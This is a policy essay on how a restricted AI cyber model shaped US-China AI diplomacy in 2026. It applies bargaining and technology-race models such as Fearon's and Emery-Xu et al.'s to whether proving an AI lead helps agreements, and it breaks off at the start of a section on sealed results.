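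Many of the same commentators were suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, read the announcement partly as a pricing strategy ahead of a possible stock market listing. Anthropic had added a new and more expensive tier above its existing models, and anyone who wanted the best model had to join Glasswing. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, compared the arrangement to collecting protection money. It imagined Anthropic warning companies that dangerous people would soon have similar tools, then deciding whom to protect according to their payments and values.

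This cynicism was compatible with taking the danger seriously, since a protection racket only works if the danger is real. Founder Park worried more that withheld models would leave Chinese companies permanently behind, because they could no longer distil the best model and would find it harder even to learn how it solved problems. A pseudonymous article in GeekPark, Founder Park's parent publication, defended Anthropic's decision as a cautious way to warn people without exposing them to the danger.

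Security specialists qualified their reactions more. A Chinese researcher using the name Wen'an told the outlet X.PIN that if everything in Anthropic's technical post was true, half the people in his field might as well jump into a river. He then said he was exaggerating and that the published flaws would not empty anyone's payment account. But he worried that people without expertise might soon be able to carry out attacks that had needed months of skilled work, so he thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first.

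Analysts in China for the market research firm IDC saw a different problem, which was that Chinese companies would stay exposed to software flaws for longer than Glasswing's members. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies depend on much of the same open-source software as everybody else, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Glasswing's members could find and fix these flaws early, while Chinese companies had to search with weaker tools. The analysts also expected the members' shared research to widen the gap in security technology.

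The analysts' complaint was partly right. Repairs to open-source software are public, so some of Glasswing's work also protects Chinese users. But users everywhere take time to install a repair, and during that time it can show attackers where the flaw is. Chinese companies also have their own systems, which no Glasswing partner will examine. They had good reason to feel less safe after the announcement, even though its stated purpose was defence.

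### Chinese officials and the fear of a weapon

Less is known about what officials thought in the first weeks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast discussion before the leaders' meeting in May, one speaker had heard conflicting accounts from people who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. By these accounts, some officials played Mythos down as one more hacking tool, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it.

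Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* relays a *New York Times* report that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and that they refused. This happened at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the news alarmed the White House National Security Council. If those officials were right, part of the Chinese government took the claims about Mythos seriously enough to want the model, or at least wanted to test them.

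By August the concern had become more pointed. *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Beijing planned no immediate action against the company but was preparing possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies.

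Meanwhile, American policy had made the model look more like a weapon. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners anywhere. Anthropic disabled both until it reached a settlement with the administration. *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. If the suspicion was correct, some people in China could have judged the model for themselves.

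Anthropic's relations with its own government gave Beijing mixed evidence. The company had told American officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but it was also in a dispute with the administration over military use of its AI, and federal agencies were banned from using its technology. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute with suspicion. It argues that Anthropic has deep ties to the military and has built its reputation on two limits, no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit would stop the United States from using the model to break into Chinese networks.

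At the end of August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, attacked Anthropic in a post, saying it had caught "the American disease". According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, the post called American proposals for control an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined. Yet earlier that month the same account had proposed that developers release future models in tiers, with access depending on each model's power and risk. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos. The account objected much less to restricting dangerous models than to who was deciding.

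### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The two governments had held one official dialogue on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay by a commentator who takes part in unofficial talks between experts from both countries, the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's industry. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. On 24 April 2026, seventeen days after Anthropic's announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping.

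Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Before the meeting, White House officials said systems like Mythos made a "channel of communication" with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly cooperating on "guardrails", but he gave no details. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

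When Xi visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name reflects Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" and does not mean that either country had built a machine far beyond human ability. Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

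Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging advice on testing would fall well short of letting each side test the other's models.

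Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, the new understanding covers far more military decisions than the 2024 agreement, but neither government described a way to check whether the other was complying.

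Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian news article, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

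### What moved each government

The case for crediting Mythos is that the administration had neglected the subject for over a year, then put it on the agenda within weeks of the announcement, and that White House officials named the model as a reason. The Geopolitechs essay compares Mythos with other shocks that pushed governments into agreements, such as the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents.

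But the evidence is much stronger for an effect on Washington than on Beijing. China had already attended the Geneva talks two years earlier. Before the May summit it proposed a formal dialogue under Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, though neither man's ministry specialises in AI. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith because its first priority was to catch up. He is a firm critic of China's approach, but China did use the Geneva meeting to complain about American restrictions.

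Washington also had reasons to hold talks whether or not Mythos had impressed anyone. In May Bessent said the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". If American companies restricted access to their best hacking models while Chinese companies released theirs for anyone to download, criminals could use the Chinese ones. Dario Amodei had estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos in six to twelve months. The Geopolitechs essay adds that American safety reviews would slow American releases, which gave Washington a reason to want similar reviews in China.

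Bessent had a simpler explanation. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as saying that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and that they would not be happening if China were as far ahead. Chinese state media and commentators later said the opposite, that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Each account flatters the side that gave it, but both could be partly true, since a government that is ahead but expects to be caught has more reason to talk than one that is sure of its lead.

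Whatever started the talks, Beijing agreed to little that would bind it. Even if Beijing had been convinced of Mythos's abilities, other obstacles would have remained. Many Chinese analysts doubt that a future Congress or president would keep an American promise. Some Chinese experts also fear that joint testing of models would let the United States collect intelligence on Chinese companies, much as Stalin feared that inspectors would expose his shortage of uranium.

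Anthropic's success in persuading people may not carry over to abilities such as planning military campaigns or finding submarines, because the AI's owner could not safely publish anything as easy to check as a repaired software flaw.

### How long the advantage lasted

Anthropic's advantage over its American competitors seems to have been brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the announcement. In a few months, the AI Security Institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI's hacking abilities from eight months to 4.7. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. The newer version of Mythos still did better than GPT-5.5, so Anthropic remained ahead,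 but it was no longer the only company with this ability.

The American advantage over China lasted longer. DeepSeek V4 was far behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking puzzles in April. Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap in general ability by July, but the gap in hacking can be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability.

Anthropic later loosened its own restrictions. In April it had declined to release Mythos Preview beyond a select group. On 6 October it announced that qualifying security professionals could apply for access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, though it still screened applicants.

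Diplomacy moved more slowly than the technology. The two governments took more than five months after the announcement to agree on an incident channel. When they met in Shenzhen, more than seven months after the announcement, they had still not defined any guardrails, and the period in which Amodei had expected Chinese models to match Mythos had already begun.

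## How doubt about the lead changes a rival's choice

A government that believed everything Anthropic said about Mythos could still expect to do better without a deal than with one.

### Why governments miss deals they would both prefer

The standard account of why bargaining fails comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which asks why governments ever fight when both sides lose lives and money by doing so. Both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever result the war would produce.

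Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would lower each side's payoff by 0.1. The first country can expect 0.5 from a war, and the second 0.3. Any settlement that gives the first country between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better than war for both. If the odds change, this range moves but doesn't disappear.

An explanation of a war must therefore show what stopped the two governments from reaching a settlement, not just that war looked worthwhile to each side or that no world government existed to prevent it. Fearon finds two good explanations.

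Rival governments can fail to reach a settlement because each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misstate them. Suppose the first country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.85. It will now refuse any settlement below 0.75, while the second country, still believing the old odds, will concede no more than 0.7. The first country could announce its weapon, but a country without one would get a better settlement by making the same announcement if it were believed, so the second country has good reason to ignore such announcements.

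The other answer is the commitment problem. Suppose neither side has any secrets, and both know that the first country's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.95 next year. The second country can expect 0.3 from fighting now. From next year it can expect at most 0.15, because the first country will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.85. The first country would like to avoid a war while it is weaker, so it has every reason to promise not to use its future strength, but next year it will have every reason to break that promise. Fearon argues that a rational government might start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger, because of this commitment problem and not because of the growth in power itself.

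He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because governments can usually offer other compensation. Being first to superintelligence may also look indivisible, but the benefits and safeguards are easier to share, which is why Aschenbrenner's proposal offers them.

Evidence of an AI lead helps with the first problem by narrowing the disagreement about who would win, but it can make the second worse.

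### How much proof an offer needs

A calculation shows how the two problems interact. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real country. The laggard, the country that is behind, can race or accept a deal. Winning the race has a payoff of 1 and losing has a payoff of 0. The laggard assigns probability q to the leader's advantage being decisive. If it is decisive, the laggard would win a race with probability 0.05, and if not, with probability 0.45. Racing lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.10 in either case.

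value of racing = 0.05q + 0.45(1 − q) − 0.10 = 0.35 − 0.40q

The laggard should accept a deal worth s when s is at least 0.35 − 0.40q, so a better offer needs less proof. For a deal worth 0.05, q must be at least 0.75. For a deal worth 0.20, it must be at least 0.375. A deal worth 0.35 needs no proof, because it matches the most the laggard could expect from racing.

This assumes that the leader keeps its promise. Suppose instead that the leader would honour the deal only if its lead turned out not to be decisive, and would otherwise break it and leave the laggard with nothing. The deal is then worth only s(1 − q) to the laggard, which needs more convincing to accept it.

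| Value of the deal if the leader keeps it | Lowest q at which the laggard accepts a reliable promise | Lowest q if a decisive lead would make the leader break it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Distrust reduces the value of the generous deal the most, because the laggard has more to lose if the leader breaks it. A leader that wants a deal can improve its evidence, its offer or its reliability. In this example, making the promise on a deal worth 0.20 fully reliable does as much as doubling the laggard's estimated probability that the lead is decisive, from 0.375 to 0.75.

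Suppose that racing also reduces the leader's payoff by 0.10, and that the two sides' shares of any deal add up to 1. A leader with a decisive lead expects 0.85 from racing, so it will offer the laggard at most 0.15. A leader whose lead is not decisive expects only 0.45 and would offer up to 0.55 if it had to, but it would do much better by pretending its lead is decisive and offering 0.15. This is Fearon's reason for misstatement, and it means that a confident claim and a low offer don't prove that the lead is decisive.

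A generous offer can also backfire. A leader sure of victory would offer less than 0.20, so the laggard may conclude from an offer of 0.20 that the lead is smaller than it had thought. The leader can avoid this only if it has another reason to be generous that the laggard believes. One such reason is fear that a race would end in disaster for everybody, which is the main subject of the formal models of technology races.

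### What happens when rivals can see the gap

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) asks whether a race is safer when each side knows how capable the other is. In its model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each starts with a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race equals its capability minus its safety level. The winner then deploys the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability that the deployment goes well, and if it doesn't, a disaster hits both states.

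A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures the enmity between them. At η = 1, a rival's safe win is worth no more to the state than a disaster.

The better performer does not always win. With performances k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. Decisiveness tends to be low early in a technology's development, when luck matters and nobody knows which approach will work, and higher when the remaining steps are clear.

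The effect of revealing capabilities is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If both states know the gap in capability, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by η, up to 1. Suppose η is 0.9. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can take every precaution, because the laggard could overtake it only by accepting risks that would make winning worthless. With a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety level falls to 0.5. With a gap of 0.09, the laggard could win by skipping safety work, so the leader skips most of it too. Its safety level falls to 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

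When capabilities are private, each state knows only its own, and the weaker it believes itself to be, the more safety it gives up. Revealing the gap therefore makes a race safer if the rivals turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they turn out to be close. The overall effect depends on decisiveness (m). In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with η at 0.9, races with public capabilities are safer when m is below about 6, and those with private capabilities are safer above that. Races in which neither state knows even its own capability are the safest, or tie for safest with private capabilities, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help it.

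This result is awkward for people who want the United States to prove its lead to China. They usually assume high decisiveness, meaning that a small advantage could decide everything. They also face a determined rival whose AI models trailed by five to ten months on most estimates in spring 2026. There is no way to convert months into the race model's units, so nobody can say whether that gap is large or small. If it is small, the advocates' own assumption about decisiveness implies that proving the lead would make the race more dangerous.

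A related abstract, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reaches a similar result about the laggard. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. If the laggard is bitterly hostile and nearly equal, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. In this model, the danger falls once the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

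In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States began building its own quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four years later the American total was over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of a country racing because it believes, without proof, that it is far behind. They suggest that the buildup might not have happened if the Soviet Union had shared its true capabilities.

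That seems right, but only because the truth would have shown that the Soviet Union was behind. The same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union proved a real lead by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States responded by speeding up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the model, the difference arises because the gap in satellites was small. But the rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet missile, so satellites and missiles are hard to treat as separate races with different gaps. American resources probably explain more, since a country with the means to catch up usually tries to.

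South Africa avoided such a response by keeping its weapons secret. It built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own. The best examples of states accepting that they are behind come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. But by the time they joined, several countries had large arsenals, and all of them put pressure on Argentina and Brazil. A single leader with a few months' advantage has much less with which to persuade a rival to accept being behind.

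The model also leaves out most of what a government negotiating over AI would care about. Its two states can't make offers, sign agreements, spend more money, start a war or choose whether to reveal their capabilities. Both also know how decisive the race is, whereas in reality Washington and Beijing might disagree about that more than about anything else. A government that wrongly thinks its rival expects a winner-takes-all race may cut corners in response.

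### Paying a rival to stay out

The model in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), does let the leader make an offer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they aren't building weapons. In the model, two states build up knowledge over time, with no fixed end date. Progress is partly random, each advance brings some immediate benefit, and some advances harm both sides. The first state to reach a major milestone, called transformative AI, gets a large reward, and the other suffers a loss. In every period, a state can also share what it has discovered.

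In the model, the leader cannot get the laggard to stop racing by offering money. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses the offer at the start.

Sharing knowledge avoids the commitment problem because it keeps the laggard in contention, so the lead never becomes complete. Each discovery the laggard receives would help it resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. In return for giving up work on the most dangerous technology, the laggard gets other discoveries without having to make them itself and avoids mistakes the leader has already made. This is the only race model discussed here that offers an answer to the commitment problem.

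When being first is very valuable and smaller advances are valuable too, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard too far behind can't pressure the leader into sharing anything, while one too close presumably won't give up because its chance of winning is too good. When smaller advances have little value, the leader can simply persuade a distant laggard that competing is pointless.

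Stafford and Trager find, in extensions of the model, that such deals can survive even when one side can't fully observe whether the other is complying. They point out that a leader can't easily profit from a discovery while hiding it, since a better product would reveal it. But the basic model assumes that both sides understand what a "unit" of research is, and they leave the problem of measuring research to others. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

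For AI, most of the difficulty lies in the measurement problem they set aside. If the bargain needs a moderate gap, both governments must agree that the gap is moderate, and estimates of the gap for a single Chinese model ranged from two months to more than ten. Research methods are also among the most valuable things an AI leader could disclose. Their value makes the offer worth accepting, but American companies own them, and a government would have to compel or compensate those companies. Trump has said that he doesn't want to give up the American lead, which rules out the bargain for now.

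The nuclear precedent supports the idea only in part. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Help with civilian nuclear power seems to have influenced some of the others, including Egypt and Ukraine. But critics worry that this help also spread weapons technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was never a bargain between rivals competing for first place. When the United States alone had the bomb, the Soviet Union refused terms that would have left it in second place.

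### Doubt that makes a pause easier

Some researchers want both countries to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a government would do this out of self-interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. C measures how bad that disaster would be compared with a safe win worth 1, so C = 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. W measures how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1. σ (sigma) measures uncertainty, and a larger σ makes the stronger side less sure of winning.

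If its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

where r is the chance that the rival would win if both paused.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states, W = 1 and r = 0.5. A mutual pause holds if both states think C is at least 1.6 when σ is 0.1, or at least 0.76 when σ is 0.2. Doubling the uncertainty thus roughly halves the fear needed for a mutual pause. For a state that suspects the other of racing, the level of C above which it would still pause falls by about three-quarters, from 8.9 to 2.2. When C is between the two thresholds for a given σ, both states would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust.

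A known lead makes a voluntary pause harder for the laggard. Suppose one side is ahead by 0.2 and σ is 0.1. The leader would willingly pause whatever it thinks of the danger, since it would probably win anyway. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. It will hold back only if it thinks C is at least 3.6. With σ at 0.2, that threshold drops to 1.6.

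Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, σ equals 1 ÷ m, where m is decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and both determine how reliably the stronger side wins. The doubt that makes a pause easier is therefore doubt that being ahead will decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues do not model doubt about the size of the lead. They guess, citing earlier work, that it would also make a pause easier, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that hiding capabilities reduces danger only when the race is highly decisive.

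In the earlier calculation, a laggard became more willing to accept a deal as it grew more convinced that the lead was decisive. The moratorium model gives a different result because it offers the laggard nothing in return for pausing. A pause leaves the laggard behind, with a small chance of winning later. Proof of a decisive lead can persuade a rival to leave the race in return for compensation, but it gives the rival no reason to leave without it.

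The model is also limited because its two states choose once and at the same time, they can't choose to race more carefully, and the race ends as soon as one side succeeds. Roussel and colleagues treat self-interest as necessary for a moratorium but not sufficient, since governments would also need a way to verify it. They argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government institutes that test AI. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it shows what researchers and the American public think. Little of it shows how Xi Jinping or his advisers would weigh a loss of control against an American victory.

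### When proof provokes an attack

A rival that can't win the race and doesn't trust the deal can instead sabotage the leader's programme. In the earlier example, the deal is worth 0.20 if kept, but the leader would break it if its lead were decisive. Suppose that sabotage, after allowing for its costs and its small chance of success, is worth 0.02 to the laggard whatever the size of the lead. The laggard races when q is below 0.75 and accepts the deal when q is between 0.75 and 0.90. Above 0.90, it chooses sabotage because the deal is worth less than 0.02.

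In this example, a leader that keeps adding proof can make its rival too certain of the lead to sign the deal. If the leader's promise were reliable, the deal would be worth 0.20 at every level of certainty, and no amount of proof would make sabotage attractive. Once a rival is fairly convinced, a leader gains more by making its promise believable than by making its lead more obvious.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that both of the problems he identifies, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one arm. In the model, the estimated time until the weaker state finishes predicts a preventive war better than the existence of its programme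 does. In an AI race the threatened state would be the one behind, and it would find attacking much harder, but the point about timing probably still applies, so a demonstration that a system works might alarm a rival less than evidence that its successor is months away.

Rendall and colleagues have doubts about a preventive strike, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, so a government might take such a risk to avoid a lasting defeat. They also see danger beyond data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes of any crisis over the island. A state that fears for its nuclear forces could become quicker to use them in a crisis, or hand launch decisions to machines, even if its fear were unjustified.

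### A rival that hopes to catch up

China does not appear to be anywhere near that certain. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit. In the illustrative calculation, a government that put q at 0.2 would value racing at 0.27, so it would turn down the deal worth 0.20 even if it trusted the leader completely.

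McGuire describes Chinese beliefs from outside, and as a former American official who distrusts Beijing's motives, he may underrate its interest in safety. But the gap is a matter of months and shrank over the summer, so Chinese leaders have good reason to hope they can catch up. They risk little by talking and waiting unless the gap is about to widen.

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is limited, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. Anyone who believes this will take an American invitation to negotiate as a sign that the lead is small. They will also expect coercion if the United States proves its lead is large, so better evidence of a large lead would give them more reason to build up their own strength.

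The history fits this view only loosely. The United States offered international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it had a monopoly, though on terms that let it keep its advantage until the last stage. In 2026, with a lead of months in AI, it negotiated while tightening its chip restrictions. The belief could shape Chinese policy even if it is wrong. A leader could weaken that belief by making a concession it did not need to make.

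Drexler's post *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests that better evidence might not reach the people who need it. Scientists, intelligence analysts, military planners and political leaders in the same government can hold different views of a rival's strength, and secrecy stops them from sharing what they know. A Chinese engineer who has tested an American model may be certain of things that a general has never heard. Drexler expects such doubts to last, because research follows many paths at once, some secret, and new methods keep proving forecasts based on computing power wrong.

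He finds this hopeful, because if neither side can count on winning, both should prefer arrangements that would serve them whether they turn out to be ahead or behind. He proposes starting with steps that require little sacrifice, such as joint work on verification methods and safety standards, while each side keeps its current strategy. Later, once AI could produce large numbers of purely defensive weapons, both could rely on those instead.

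Doubt can also encourage either side to keep racing, which weakens this argument. A government that isn't sure it will lose may see a chance of winning, as McGuire thinks China does. Drexler's strongest reason for caution, that the loser might react violently, applies more to the leader than to the laggard. Doubt about who will win allows both sides to hold back, but each also needs to fear the race itself, which is why the harm from a disaster matters so much in the moratorium model.

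### Mutual warning

If neither side will accept limits, they might still agree to warn each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a bargain in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computing power. An undeclared run above that level would break the agreement, but a declared one could go ahead under monitoring. Neither country would have to stop, slow down or admit to being behind. Each would get notice of a large advance before it happened, and so would have less reason to start an emergency programme because of a rumour.

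Daley, a Canadian computing professor, thinks two governments would want an agreement to warn each other if both expected to keep developing AI, neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and having to react to surprises hurt them more than secrecy helped them. If a large lead could become permanent, the laggard would still welcome a warning, but the leader would refuse to give one because it would weaken its advantage. A leader that had convinced everybody, including itself, that its lead was decisive would have no reason to sign.

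This bargain therefore suits the present better than Aschenbrenner's. The American lead is real but uncertain, and it has been short enough that an American president could reasonably worry about a Chinese surprise. The bargain also requires less trust from the laggard, because if the leader stopped giving warnings, the laggard would lose a source of information but keep its own programme.

Giving warning before a training run would go further than the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September, which deals with systems that have already gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even that channel would require both governments to first make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

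A warning agreement is useful only if inspectors detect violations early. If they learn of a secret run only after the model exists and its owner has copied it, Daley says, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. Counting computation also misses some advances. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from a run below the threshold, and a developer can improve a model's results without a new training run by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

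The hardest part may be agreeing on how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection. Daley expects AI to make this problem worse, because governments that fear spying restrict inspectors, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement at home then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

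## Proving a capability without handing over the model

Foreign inspectors who test a model could also collect its answers for distillation or learn something about how its developer trained it. A leader can instead use methods that demonstrate an ability while revealing much less. Each method still requires the rival to take something on trust, and some are easier to fake than others.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

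Some research problems are much easier to check than to solve, so a leader can demonstrate a capability by publishing solutions without showing anybody its model. Mathematics is the clearest case because of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians in Beijing could run an American proof through their own copy of Lean. They would still have to read the formal statement of the theorem to check that it matches the claim, and look for the word "sorry", which Lean's users write in place of a step they have not proved.

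OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or substantial progress on ten problems in August 2026, all from an internal version of its next model, Astra. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the Lean files contain no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, from a model that was not yet public, but it checked less of this work.

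Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A rival could accept the results with Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI. It would need specialists and a lot of time to judge the others, and even specialists find some of the papers hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

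The share with Lean proofs could soon be much higher. Anthropic reports that it took 11 days to produce a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the longest and most intricate in modern mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to do the same, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

A leader gives away little by publishing proofs, because a competitor can study them without learning how to train a system that finds them. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it withheld the prompts and the model's name.

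But a correct proof looks the same whoever found it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

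The leader also chooses what to publish. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, although a group can contain several results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures as well. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had written some of the questions itself, since they were so specific. A developer with this much freedom to choose its problems can publish many results from a model that usually fails.

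Apart from software flaws, few military abilities produce answers that are this easy to check.

### Sealed results

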